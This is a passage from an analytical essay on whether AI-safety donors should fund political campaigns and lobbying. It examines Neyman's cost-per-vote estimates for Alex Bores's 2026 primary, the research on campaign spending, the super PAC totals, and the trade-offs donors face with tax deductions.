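Turnout is the only measured input, and the result depends most on one of the least certain inputs, the cost per vote. Neyman wrote that he would not be surprised if his figure of $300 per vote were wrong by a factor of two. At $150 the cost per point falls to about $42,000, and at $600 it rises to $167,000. He thought there was an even chance that the true cost per point was between $40,000 and $170,000. That range leaves almost no room for errors in the other inputs, so it was probably too narrow. A forum reader rebuilt the calculation using ranges instead of single values for most inputs, and found an even chance that the cost was between $36,000 and $380,000 for gifts made later in 2025.

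Tom Smith, who volunteered for Bores, provides some outside support for the idea that primaries are often close. He reports that about 2 per cent of open-seat primaries are decided by 100 votes or fewer, while Neyman's figures imply only about a half a per cent chance of a margin that small in this one. Tiny margins are more common in the many primaries with far fewer voters than Manhattan's, but the base rate is no reason to think Neyman exaggerated. Smith also estimates that a $3,500 gift on launch day brought in about 25 votes, close to the 26 implied by Neyman's inputs with the bonus and the deduction included. This agreement is only weak confirmation because Smith does not explain how he reached his number.

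The second half of a $7,000 gift, which is set aside for the general election, also cost less than it appeared to, because the donor gets it back if the candidate loses the primary. If the chance of losing was 80 per cent, that $3,500 would cost the donor only $700 on average, yet the campaign could include all of it in its launch-day total.

### What a seat in Congress is worth

To decide whether $85,000 per point is cheap, a donor has to know what a win would achieve. Neyman measured this as a reduction in existential risk, the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. He multiplied four numbers:

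- 5 per cent, the difference in existential risk between generally wise and generally unwise US government decisions about AI
- 10 per cent, the share of the government's importance that belongs to Congress
- 2 per cent, how much better Congress would be on AI with Bores in it
- 2, because about half of his impact might come from positions outside Congress

The product is 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. A launch-day gift of $7,000 adds about 0.08 percentage points to Bores's chances, and so reduces existential risk by about 1 in 6 million. If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, that reduction is equivalent to saving more than 1,300 lives, at about $5 each. This is why Neyman could say that the gift compared very favourably with causes other than AI even if one ignores future generations. If his estimate were a hundred times too high, the cost would still be only about $500 per life.

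All four numbers are judgements, but Neyman gave reasons for thinking that one member could matter. Congress passes a budget of about $7 trillion each year, and a representative whose top priority was AI safety might get $1 billion added for it. Bores would also know far more about the subject than most of his colleagues, so they might listen to him when they wrote AI laws. If the political mood changed, perhaps after the 2028 presidential election, he could sponsor a major safety bill.

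Still, 2 per cent is a lot for one person. An equal share of influence among the 535 voting members of Congress would be slightly under 0.2 per cent, so Neyman's figure implies that Bores would have more than ten times as much influence on AI as the average member. Doubling his impact to account for other positions he might hold is also generous. Neyman thought that Bores, if elected, had a 4 per cent chance of becoming a cabinet official, 2 per cent of becoming a governor and 0.2 per cent of becoming president. For those offices alone to double his impact, each would have to be worth about 16 times as much as his seat.

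One reader converted the result into dollars per basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) of existential risk. Neyman's figures give $4 million to $5 million, while the reader had seen $100 million described as a good bet. Here is what happens to that cost when the two most doubtful inputs change:

| Cost of one more vote | Bores makes Congress 2% better | Bores makes Congress 0.2% better |
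|---|---|---|
| $150 | $2 million | $21 million |
| $300 | $4 million | $42 million |
| $600 | $8 million | $83 million |

Every combination passes the $100 million test, but a donor who already works on AI safety is choosing between this gift and other ways of reducing the same risk. If AI research can reduce existential risk for $10 million per basis point, giving to Bores is a better use of money than research in the left-hand column but a worse one in the right-hand column, and no election or experiment will show which column is correct.

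A deeper disagreement is about what kind of law would help. One commenter on Neyman's post was troubled that Bores had called safety "the pro-innovation position" and seemed to want America to win a race to build AI. The commenter thought the best hope was for governments to ban the development of the most advanced systems until they can be made safe, and worried that a member of Congress committed to innovation might resist a ban more firmly than an ordinary Democrat, who could follow public opinion. The commenter still found it unclear whether Bores would be worse overall, since he would also make moderate safety laws more likely. Another reader replied that safety rules can protect innovation, because each company may gain from taking a risk that could bring down the whole industry. Bores was an obvious choice for a donor who wants transparency rules and safety plans, but a donor who thinks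 only a halt would be enough could reasonably doubt whether his election would be good.

### How Neyman compared Bores with other gifts

At $85,000 per point, $8.5 million buys the equivalent of one certain win. Neyman used this figure to ask what else the same money could do. He did not mean that $8.5 million would guarantee the seat, since the rate applies only to small additional amounts.

He guessed that using training programmes to create one AI policy career that would not otherwise have happened would cost $500,000 to $1 million. At that rate, $8.5 million would create about ten careers. He thought ten such people would probably do substantially less good than Bores in Congress, though perhaps not ten times less.

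For technical research, Neyman expected Bores's election to bring about $50 million a year in extra federal funding for work on existential risk from AI, equivalent to a 5 per cent chance each year of winning a $1 billion budget item. Over a two-year term, that is $100 million. He conceded that the government would spend the money less well than private donors do. After adjusting for a top earner's lost deduction, the government's grants would need to be about 13 per cent as good per dollar as a private donor's for the political gift to match a charitable one. That threshold is low if the $50 million is realistic, but the figure is another guess, and Bores would have been a first-term representative and probably one of few members interested in the issue.

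Neyman rated giving to Bores as two to three times as good as the next best political gift he knew of, building relationships with existing members of Congress, and two to ten times as good as giving to a couple of other candidates. He expected opportunities as good as Bores only once every year or two, and did not claim that politics in general was this good.

Another came two days later, when Scott Wiener announced that he was running for the San Francisco House seat held by Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker. Wiener was the California state senator behind SB 1047 and a later AI transparency law, SB 53. In *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener* (2025), Neyman rated a launch-day gift to him at 75 per cent of the value of one to Bores. Of those 75 points, 58 came from improving Wiener's chances of winning, 11 from showing him that people concerned about AI would support him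 after two hard legislative fights, and 6 from making Pelosi slightly more likely to retire.

Wiener was an unusually effective legislator, but he cared about many other issues, especially housing, and already had plenty of donors. Most of all, Neyman was unsure whether Pelosi would run again. He put the chance of her retiring at 60 per cent, though he admitted he was "flying blind", and gave Wiener a 45 per cent chance of winning if she retired and 10 per cent if she didn't. Anthropic employees gave Wiener's campaign more than $110,000, according to Transformer.

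### The value of a gift fell about fourfold in six months

In April 2026, two months before the primary, Neyman revised his estimates in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*. He estimated that a $3,500 gift would win about five votes and raise Bores's chances by slightly more than 0.01 percentage points. His estimate for the same gift on launch day was about 0.04 points, so the cost of raising Bores's chances by one percentage point had risen from $85,000 to almost $350,000.

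Neyman had expected part of this drop. The last fundraising report before the primary had passed, so a gift no longer helped to attract endorsements, and losing the launch-day bonus divided its value by 2.5. Bores and the outside groups had also raised and spent more than Neyman expected, so each new advertisement would achieve less, and he now thought campaign spending moved votes slightly less than he had before. Together, these two changes divided the value by about 2.5 again. The race had stayed close, which multiplied the value by about 1.5. The three factors multiply to 0.24. Neyman explained them after a reader noticed that the new estimate was lower than the old one, although the post had mentioned only an upward revision.

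By June, Smith thought that $3,500 brought in about four votes, but that only 250 votes were needed to shift the odds by one point. At that rate, a point cost about $220,000, somewhat less than Neyman's April figure. The difference comes entirely from how close Smith thought the race was.

Neyman still considered Bores's campaign substantially more cost-effective than any other available gift for making AI go well. He now gave Bores a 30 per cent chance of winning, and thought a win would be worth more than before for three reasons. First, Leading the Future had spent about $2.5 million attacking Bores, and Neyman's contacts in Washington told him that people were advising members of Congress to avoid AI safety or risk the same treatment. A win would make that threat less credible. Second, the attacks had drawn so much attention to Bores's views on AI that other House Democrats would probably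 treat him as their expert on it. Third, his new prominence made him more likely to reach higher office.

Making the threat look empty helps only if politicians draw the wrong lesson. Neyman thought the attacks had raised Bores's chances by bringing him favourable coverage, and that nobody should judge the network's strength from a single race. But he expected members of Congress to react very differently to a one-point win and a one-point loss. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* reports that Bores then lost by 35 to 39.1 per cent, which does not show that a 30 per cent forecast was wrong.

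Neyman's ranking is hard to check because he did not publish a new figure for the value of a win. In October he had put the next best political gift at a third to a half of the value of a launch-day gift to Bores. A gift to Bores had since fallen to about a quarter of its launch-day value, assuming a win was worth the same as before. If the next best gift had kept its value, Bores would have fallen behind it unless a win had become worth at least a third more, and perhaps twice as much. But the alternatives may have lost value too, since Wiener, whom Neyman still ranked second, had also lost his launch-day bonus.

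### Advice that outsiders cannot check

Bores and Wiener are unusual in having a public calculation. Neyman wrote that he could say little about most other political opportunities because they were sensitive, and Stein-Perlman offers his recommendations by private message. When Neyman invited readers of *Coming Around To Political Donations* to sign up for his recommendations, one reader, who had expected something like a newsletter, asked why the form had fields for a phone number and a professional reference.

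Advisers have sensible reasons for discretion. A super PAC that knows which candidates AI safety donors plan to support can attack those candidates early, and a lobbyist building a relationship with a senator may not want strangers discussing it online. But secrecy also prevents the kind of checking that improved Neyman's public estimates, where one reader tested his ranges and another caught an unexplained change. A donor who receives a private tip can judge the adviser's general competence but can't easily find out how the adviser's earlier tips turned out.

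The movement has reason to want independent checks. In 2022 many of its members gave to Carrick Flynn, a congressional candidate in Oregon who campaigned on preventing pandemics, and he lost by a wide margin. *Choosing causes re Flynn for Oregon*, a later forum post, calls the donations reasonable but raises concerns about how the community reached its decision. Its author had been less enthusiastic than every prominent member they saw comment on the election. Kaufman, who had given to Flynn, concluded that donors should find out early whether voters like a candidate, and that having already won an election locally is a very useful sign. Bores had done so. These checks improve the choice of candidates by helping donors estimate who can win, but they don't help estimate how much a winner will achieve.

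### Is research really covered?

Independent donors can also have a special role in research, where their gifts are tax-deductible, because billionaires don't already fund all the good work. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving (2025) published its staff's suggestions for individual donors. Its technical AI safety team chose METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do without human help. Coefficient does not fund METR, and METR refuses money from AI companies to avoid conflicts of interest. Its founder, Beth Barnes, says hiring is the main limit on publishing more and better research, and METR has to offer salaries that compete with those companies' pay.

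One strong counterexample is enough to show that a donor can't assume her research dollar will merely replace a billionaire's, even though Coefficient Giving cautions that its staff did not necessarily pick the best option available. Coefficient also estimates that outside donors can usually find gifts 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as its main donors' last grants. If the best of these gifts are deductible, a top earner should compare political gifts with them rather than with the average research grant. A cash gift to a candidate, which isn't deductible, would then have to do about 3 to 8 times as much good per dollar as one of those last grants.

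Political giving can also become crowded. *The Flood*, by Leicht, argues that Washington has only a handful of AI safety groups able to use large sums, and that most of them share the same narrow strategy. Leicht expects newly rich employees of AI companies either to give these groups more than they can use well or to hold back altogether. Limits on gifts protect candidates' campaigns to some extent, because no single donor can overfund them. But the limits did not protect the value of gifts to Bores, because super PACs could spend without limit in the same race. By April, Neyman believed that a $3,500 gift would improve Bores's chances only a quarter as much as the October estimate had implied.

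## Does political money change results as much as that case assumes?

Neyman's case for giving to Bores assumes that money wins votes at roughly the price he guessed, and that the winner then changes what the government does about AI. Political scientists have studied both assumptions for decades, but mostly in races and on bills unrelated to AI. Two primaries are a more direct but cruder test. Donors worried about catastrophic risks backed a candidate in Oregon in 2022 and Bores in New York in 2026, and both lost despite millions of dollars of outside help.

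### What campaign spending does to votes

The best-known sceptical paper is *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder. Candidates, parties and interest groups spent about $3 billion on the national elections of 2000, when the federal government was spending around $2 trillion a year. If gifts reliably bought policy, companies should have been giving far more. Most of the money came from individuals in modest sums, and people gave more as their incomes rose. The researchers concluded that people give mainly to take part in politics rather than as an investment. They also reviewed nearly 40 studies of whether contributions changed how legislators voted. In about three out of four tests, contributions had either no statistically significant effect or the opposite of the expected effect.

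That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to change a sitting legislator's mind with a donation. It is weaker evidence about whether money can change who sits in the legislature. A shortage of political money also doesn't prove that such money achieves little, because people may give too little to causes that benefit everyone. A company keeps the subsidy it lobbies for, but a donor who makes a catastrophe less likely pays the full cost herself while the whole world shares the benefit.

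Measuring how spending affects votes is hard because strong candidates attract both votes and money. Levitt (1994), in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending*, avoided this problem by studying rematches between the same two House candidates, whose budgets had changed since their earlier race while their talents hardly had. An extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, gained a candidate less than a third of a percentage point of the vote. In a race with 200,000 voters, that is at most about 660 votes, so each vote cost at least $150, or nearly $400 in today's money. Neyman's guess of $300 is therefore believable, if slightly optimistic.

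Newer work suggests that the type of election matters a lot. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman pooled 40 field experiments and added nine of their own. The experiments compared randomly chosen voters whom campaigns contacted, mostly by post, by phone or at the door, with voters they didn't. In general elections, the best estimate of the average effect on which candidate people chose was zero. Contact long before election day sometimes persuaded people, but the effect faded. Campaigns had more success in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on a party label.

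Television advertising is harder to randomise, so *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) compared neighbouring counties in different television markets, which saw different advertisements, across elections from 2000 to 2018. It found that advertising wins votes, mostly by persuading people rather than raising turnout, and matters much more in races for lower offices than for president.

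Neyman chose an open primary for a House seat, which is close to the setting where this research finds campaign money has the most effect. The same studies provide little evidence that donations help candidates in ordinary general elections.

### What lobbying achieves

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington over four years, using interviews with more than 300 lobbyists and officials. The side with more money did not win much more often than the other side. Usually policy did not change, so the side defending it won. Safety lobbyists have been both seeking new policy and defending existing policy. They therefore start at a disadvantage when they ask Congress to pass its first strict AI safety law, but have the advantage when they defend the state laws of New York and California against a national law that would override them.

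Lobbying for something narrow can bring large returns. De Figueiredo and Silverman (2006), in *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying*, studied federal money that Congress sets aside for named universities. A university with a home-state senator on the Senate committee that allocates spending received $11 to $17 for each dollar it spent on lobbying. A university with a local representative on the House committee received $20 to $36. For universities with neither, the return was about zero.

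If AI safety lobbyists could win even $11 of research funding for each dollar they spent, the government would need to use that funding only about 14 per cent as well as a private donor for lobbying to match a top earner's deductible cash gift. However, AI companies campaign against safety rules, whereas hardly anyone campaigns against a new laboratory at a state university.

Kang's study of the energy industry, *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), is closer to that kind of contest. It covered all federal energy legislation in one two-year Congress and estimated how much companies' spending changed each policy's chance of becoming law. The effect was very small, yet the average return on lobbying was over 130 per cent, because the policies were worth so much to the companies. Neyman reasons about Bores in the same way, multiplying a small change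 in probability by very high stakes. But those stakes are harder to value than a tax credit, whose worth an energy company can calculate.

Experiments on legislators have given mixed results. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Bergan and Cole arranged for constituents to phone randomly chosen Michigan legislators about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made those legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. In *The Limits of Lobbying* (2024), Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer found that lobbying had no effect in four field experiments in two state legislatures. It may matter who is asking, so a group with members in many districts may get more from its money than one that only employs professional lobbyists.

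Gifts to candidates may help lobbyists too. Kalla and Broockman ran another experiment, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), with an advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet its local members. All the members had given to political campaigns, but the group told only some of the offices that they were donors. Senior officials in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often as in the others. A meeting doesn't guarantee a vote, but the Center for AI Policy's lobbyists spent their days trying to get meetings.

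### Oregon, 2022

Carrick Flynn, who had worked on AI policy and pandemic preparedness, ran for the Democratic nomination in Oregon's new 6th district. Protect Our Future, a super PAC funded mainly by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, spent more than $10 million on the race. Flynn also received about 450 direct donations from outside Oregon, many from effective altruists and many at the legal maximum, then $5,800. He came second of nine candidates with about 18 per cent of the vote. Andrea Salinas, a state legislator who had about $1 million in super PAC support, won with about 37 per cent.

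A local Democratic organiser put the cost at $1,200 for each vote Flynn received. Some of those voters would have chosen him anyway, so each vote the money won must have cost more.

The organiser thought the advertising had made Flynn famous but had taught voters little about him. Viewers sometimes saw three of his advertisements in an hour of television, then asked the organiser what he had done. Fewer than ten Oregonians outside his family had given to his campaign, while Salinas had received more than 750 gifts from within the state. The organiser thought the effective altruists would have done more for pandemic preparedness by spending the money on persuading Salinas to take it up. Neyman apparently took that option seriously, since he later ranked building relationships with sitting members of Congress just behind giving to Bores.

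A supporter who had given Flynn the maximum donation wrote that Flynn would probably have won if he had first held local office. The supporter also wrote that future candidates should vote in every election, because opponents had discovered that Flynn had voted in only 2 of the previous 30. Flynn's ties to effective altruism did him little harm, but his link to cryptocurrency money hurt him, although he seemed to have no strong views on cryptocurrency. Bankman-Fried had also given $1 million to $2 million each to support several more experienced candidates, most of whom won or were likely to. The supporter inferred that voters forgive outside money when a candidate has a record, but those candidates may have been favourites anyway.

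The same supporter noticed that people urging others to give had wrongly treated betting odds of about 50 per cent each for Flynn and Salinas as proof that the result would be close. The odds showed only that the winner was uncertain. They would be the same if each candidate were equally likely to win by a landslide, and an extra hundred votes would not change the result of a landslide. Neyman avoided this error with Bores by estimating the chance of a narrow loss separately from the chance of winning.

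### Who spent what in New York

News reports of outside spending on Bores differ by millions of dollars, mostly because they stopped counting on different dates or left out different groups. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which compiles official filings, showed less than $10 million in early June. A week before the vote, the Associated Press report *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) gave a much higher figure. The total had risen again by the time of *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). The news site The Information put it at nearly $30 million.

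| Source | For Bores | Against Bores | Who it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, early June | $5.5 million | $4.2 million | AI super PACs |
| Brown and colleagues, 17 June | Over $10 million, plus $3.5 million pledged | $7.6 million | Groups partly funded by Anthropic, a crypto billionaire, and Leading the Future |
| Rogelberg, 26 June | $19 million | $8 million | Super PACs on both sides of the AI debate |
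| Sledge, October | $21.3 million for and against combined | | Leading the Future and Public First only |
| Stan, November | About $15 million | Over $8.1 million | Leading the Future and Public First only |

The sources agree that Leading the Future spent about $8 million. Subtracting that from Sledge's total, which comes from election filings, leaves about $13 million for Public First, somewhat less than the $15 million Stan reports. Committees outside both networks presumably spent the other $4 million to $6 million in Bores's favour. Two of them, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC, had spent about $2.5 million by early June. Chris Larsen, the crypto billionaire in the table, is an Anthropic investor who had pledged $3.5 million, some of which may have gone through these committees. A total of about $27 million therefore fits the filings reasonably well.

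But that total leaves out the money spent for and against Bores's main rival, Micah Lasher. Former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to support Lasher, according to Rogelberg. Campaign Finance Dashboard's *Micah Charles Lasher* shows that by mid-June the super PAC Stand for New York had spent $8.7 million for him and another group had spent $2 million against him. Including this spending, outside groups spent about $21 million to help Bores and about $18 million to hurt him, so his side's advantage was only about $3 million.

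### Did the result contradict the model?

Bores lost by about 5,000 votes, or roughly 4 percentage points, which implies that about 120,000 people voted. Neyman had expected 90,000. In October he estimated that the campaign could win a vote for $300, and in April he estimated five votes for $3,500, or $700 each. At those rates, 5,000 more votes would have cost between $1.5 million and $3.5 million. Bores lost even though super PACs spent at least five times as much supporting him.

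This seems consistent with the model once the same cost per vote is applied to the other side's spending. Neyman also assumed that a super PAC dollar is only about a quarter as effective as a dollar given early to the campaign, which raises a super PAC's cost per vote to between $1,200 and $2,800.

| Assumed cost of one vote | Votes won by $19 million for Bores | Votes won by a $3 million net advantage |
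|---|---|---|
| $300 | 63,000 | 10,000 |
| $700 | 27,000 | 4,300 |
| $1,200 | 15,800 | 2,500 |
| $2,800 | 6,800 | 1,100 |

The top row can't be right, because Bores received only about 43,000 votes altogether. The two lower rows are possible. They imply that all the outside money combined moved the margin by at most about two points, so Lasher, the favourite, unsurprisingly won. But we would expect almost the same result if money had no effect. The race is a poor test of whether money matters because both sides were well funded and their spending mostly cancelled out.

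Heavy outside spending also failed in some of New York's elections the year before. Outside groups spent $26.6 million supporting Andrew Cuomo for mayor and opposing Zohran Mamdani, who won the Democratic primary anyway, according to Citizens Union's *How Big Money Lost and Small Donors Won* (2025). In one city council race they spent $482 for each vote received by a candidate who came third. Outside support for Bores came to about $440 per vote. Super PACs tend to spend most where they fear losing, so a list of their expensive failures understates their effect.

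Money may, however, have decided a race in North Carolina. Representative Valerie Foushee led her March primary by little more than 1,000 votes, and Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) said that $1.6 million from Public First had probably helped her. Campaign Finance Dashboard later listed $2.95 million for her from a super PAC that Public First funded. At $1,200 to $2,800 a vote, that would have won between 1,050 and 2,460 votes, enough to account for her lead. Nobody can know whether it did, but in Neyman's model money matters in races this close.

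There are good reasons to think hard money goes further than super PAC money. It lets the candidate control the message, and it buys more airtime because federal law entitles candidates to a broadcaster's lowest advertising rate in the 45 days before a primary. Super PACs don't have that right and often pay several times as much. Bores could spend only half of a $7,000 gift before the primary, so raising another $3.5 million to spend by then would have taken 1,000 more donors giving the maximum, the number Scott Alexander imagined recruiting from among effective altruists. At $300 a vote, 430 donors would have been enough.

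The campaign was nowhere near having that many more donors from the AI industry. Transformer counted 122 gifts from employees of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, totaling about $357,000. Even if Bores could have spent all of it on the primary, it would have won him between 500 and 1,200 votes. The thousandth extra donor would also have achieved less than the first, because by June voters in the district had already seen tens of millions of dollars' worth of advertising. The result suggests that super PAC money is a weak substitute for hard money, but it doesn't show that hard money would have won the race.

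Bores's defeat is only weak evidence against the forecasts, because a candidate with a 20 or 30 per cent chance usually loses. Suppose someone thought Neyman's 30 per cent and a sceptic's 5 per cent were equally likely to be right. Defeat was 70 per cent likely on the first view and 95 per cent likely on the second, so that person should now put 42 per cent on Neyman's figure and 58 per cent on the sceptic's. The margin is more informative, and it favours Neyman. In October he had guessed that Lasher would get 35 per cent and Bores 25, but Bores got 35 and lost by 4 points instead of 10. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the effective altruism forum, reported that prediction markets gave Bores a 41 per cent chance shortly before the vote.

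The result raises more doubt about what a Bores win would have been worth. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and after winning he promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores. Before the vote, Public First's Brad Carson told Brown and colleagues that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that Carson's side would win either way. Neyman's valuation assumed that a Bores victory would make Congress 2 per cent better on AI, but any part of that improvement that Lasher also brings should be subtracted. If Lasher turns out to be half as useful as Bores, for example, the cost of reducing existential risk by giving to Bores rises from about $4 million per basis point to about $8 million.

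Bores had much more technical knowledge than the other leading candidate, and Neyman expected him to spend more of his time on AI, so the difference between the two candidates was probably still large. But the money would have done more good in a district where the rival candidate opposed regulation.

### Did the attacks help Bores?

Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin thinks the backlash brought Bores within a few thousand votes of winning. He also pointed out that Leading the Future did not celebrate the defeat, which he took as a sign that the group knew it had not caused Bores to lose.

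Calvin's group campaigns for AI regulation. Early polls mostly measure whether voters have heard of a candidate, so a little-known legislator with a well-funded campaign would normally have gained support by June without any attacks. Neyman had already allowed for much of the rise in October, guessing 25 per cent before Leading the Future named Bores as its main target. Bores beat that guess by 10 points. The attacks could explain at most those 10 points, and the $19 million spent on his behalf could also explain them.

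Those two explanations are hard to separate because the attacks brought in some of the supporting money. Larsen got involved because of what he described as threats by OpenAI against politicians who favour regulation, according to Brown and colleagues. Neyman's model subtracted 10 per cent from the value of a gift because a stronger Bores might provoke more opposition. It did not account for the allies whom that opposition might provoke, and the published totals show that Bores's allies outspent the attackers by more than two to one.

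### Did the loss frighten other legislators?

Leading the Future's critics believe it was copying Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry set up for the 2024 elections, and was never mainly trying to win the seat. According to Sledge, Fairshake collected a huge sum, punished candidates who wanted stricter regulation and rewarded friendly ones in both parties. It spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California, and she lost her primary. The next year Congress passed a digital currency law that the industry had wanted. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) describes Leading the Future as drawing on that success.

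Even in the crypto case, it is uncertain how much the threat contributed, because the 2024 elections also brought in a president and a Congress friendlier to the industry. But for the strategy to work, Fairshake only needed legislators to believe it had beaten Porter.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group and once worked on policy at Google, told Rogelberg that both AI networks were partly trying to send a message to other politicians. Leading the Future was warning that anyone who pushes for regulation without consulting the industry will become a target, while Public First was promising to help such people. A legislator looking at New York would have seen both happen, since Bores faced $8 million of attacks and received $19 million of support. The support is reassuring, but Bores lost, and Public First could not afford to spend as much on every ally.

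The signs after the primary mostly suggest that the threat had limited force. Lasher, the winner, said in his victory speech that he would take no instructions from either company. In Utah's primaries on the same day, the Republican state legislator Doug Fiefia, who had campaigned openly against AI super PACs, won his state Senate race. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. Axios concluded that challenging the industry was not proving politically toxic. The Democratic strategist Cooper Teboe told The Information that every candidate would now have to say where they stood on AI. Carson called the loss a "tactical defeat".

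These people all spoke up, so their cases don't show whether others were deterred, including any members of Congress who quietly decided not to sponsor a safety bill. Neyman's contacts in Washington had told him in the spring that advisers were warning members away from the subject, but nobody has published a count of sponsors or bills before and after the primary that would show whether members listened. Fiefia and Lasher also represent places where voters were unlikely to punish them for their views on AI. A legislator in a competitive seat has more reason to fear a few million dollars of attacks.

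Leading the Future's behaviour is some evidence that its attempt to make an example of Bores failed. It did not pick another target on that scale, and in October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, as Stan reports.

### How the other candidates did

Both networks have strong win records, but these are weak evidence of what their money did because, as Kovacevich told Rogelberg, AI super PACs usually back sitting members, who nearly always win. By early summer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, two were still awaiting theirs, and one, Jesse Jackson Jr., had lost. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races and lost only with Bores. Axios judged in July that no candidate was clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

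Pro-industry groups did worse in the November general election, when Democrats won control of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes these groups as struggling to turn their spending into victories. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. This was the most the industry spent on a competitive race. According to Stan, most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest contests lost.

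One would expect something like this from Kalla and Broockman's experiments. Voters in a general election mostly follow their party, and a few million dollars of campaigning about AI can't do much against a national swing. Leading the Future's spending on safe seats was also unlikely to change any results. It was presumably meant to earn the gratitude of candidates who were going to win anyway, and the meetings experiment suggests that this can be worth something.

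The swing to the Democrats also matters to safety donors. Public First Action intended its $15 million conservative project to help a dozen Republican members of Congress whom it considered supportive of AI safeguards, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). A relationship with a member is much less useful if she loses her seat or her party loses its majority, and neither depends much on how strongly she supported AI safeguards.

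The safety side's clearest success was Scott Wiener, whom Neyman had ranked second to Bores. Nancy Pelosi did retire, and Wiener won her San Francisco seat in November although she had endorsed his opponent, city supervisor Connie Chan (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). California sends the top two primary candidates to the general election whatever their party, and Wiener and Chan were both Democrats, so voters could not decide by party label. Judging by the research, this was therefore one of the few November races in which donors could expect campaign money to matter.

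In October 2025 Neyman gave Bores a 20 per cent chance of winning. His figures for Wiener come to 31 per cent after allowing for the chance that Pelosi would run again. Together the forecasts implied about 0.5 expected wins, and one of the two men won. That is a respectable record for such a small sample, but it tests Neyman's judgement of candidates, not his estimate of what a donation adds. Wiener had plenty of other donors and might well have won without any money from people worried about AI.

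## How have individual donors weighed the lost deduction and the other costs?

The 2026 forum post that urges donors to switch from research to lobbying accounts for the lost deduction by reducing the size of the gift. The donor works out what a charitable gift would have cost her after tax and gives that smaller amount to a 501(c)(4) organisation instead. If a $1 million gift to a research charity would have cost her $658,750, for example, she gives a lobbying group $658,750. She is no worse off, and the post argues that the smaller gift probably does more good because so few other funders can make it.

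### Same cost, smaller gift

The swap protects the donor's finances but leaves the recipient with 34 per cent less money, so the lobbying group must still do about 1.52 times as much good with each dollar to make up the difference. The author doesn't estimate how much more good lobbying does per dollar, and relies instead on evidence that it gets far less money than research.

The post recommends five groups, including Humans First Action, a conservative populist organisation that had held town hall meetings in ten cities. Some of the advice soon became outdated. Public First Action, another of the five, had announced more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, so a further gift there probably mattered less than the post suggests. ControlAI took only gifts of $100,000 or more, and a top earner making an equal-cost swap would have to give up a charitable gift of about $154,000 to reach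 that minimum. The author thought that gifts to candidates might do even more good, but considered lobbying groups the right starting point for most readers because gifts to candidates are public, capped and legally more complicated.

A reader of Eevee's October 2025 post on lobbying groups supposed that, given the lost tax deduction, anyone who prefers a 501(c)(4) organisation to a charity must think it at least 50 per cent more effective. Eevee answered "not necessarily", because foundations can fill a charity's funding gap more easily than a lobbying group's. Eevee added that the 50 per cent figure applies only to people who itemise their deductions, which many people, including some high earners, do not.

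Eevee is right about itemising. The point about foundations is a reason to think that a 501(c)(4) gift has a bonus, whose size depends on what the foundations would do. Suppose a charity and a lobbying group would use a dollar equally well, but a foundation might have given the charity that dollar if the donor hadn't. For a top earner giving cash, the lobbying group is the better choice if the chance of that is above 35 per cent. But the foundation will spend the dollar it saves on something else, and if that grant does half as much good, the chance has to be above 70 per cent. Eevee's argument is therefore strongest for research charities that large funders already like, and weak for charities they avoid.

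### What donors decided

Michael Dickens gives to a charity that large funders avoid. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, Dickens (2024) wrote that he had come to prefer policy work to technical research because he did not expect researchers to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe in time, but thought governments might still slow its development.

Dickens also built a rough model to compare donations to policy and research. In the model, a donation to research matters only if total spending would otherwise fall just short of what a solution costs. His median guesses were that a solution would cost $100 billion and that the field would spend $1 billion, but both were so uncertain that the two amounts still had some chance of being close. With what he called made-up numbers, policy came out about three times as cost-effective as research. Somewhat more pessimistic inputs raised the ratio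 above 1,000, while research came out ahead if researchers had close to an even chance of succeeding without government help. Dickens had chosen policy before he built the model and said he would have changed the model if research had come out ahead, so the model is more useful as an explanation of his view than as evidence for it.

Dickens admired the Center for AI Policy and noted that it was well short of its 2025 budget. He wrote on the funding website Manifund that his own budget was too limited to donate, but he encouraged others to, especially foundations and grantmakers. The center closed the following year.

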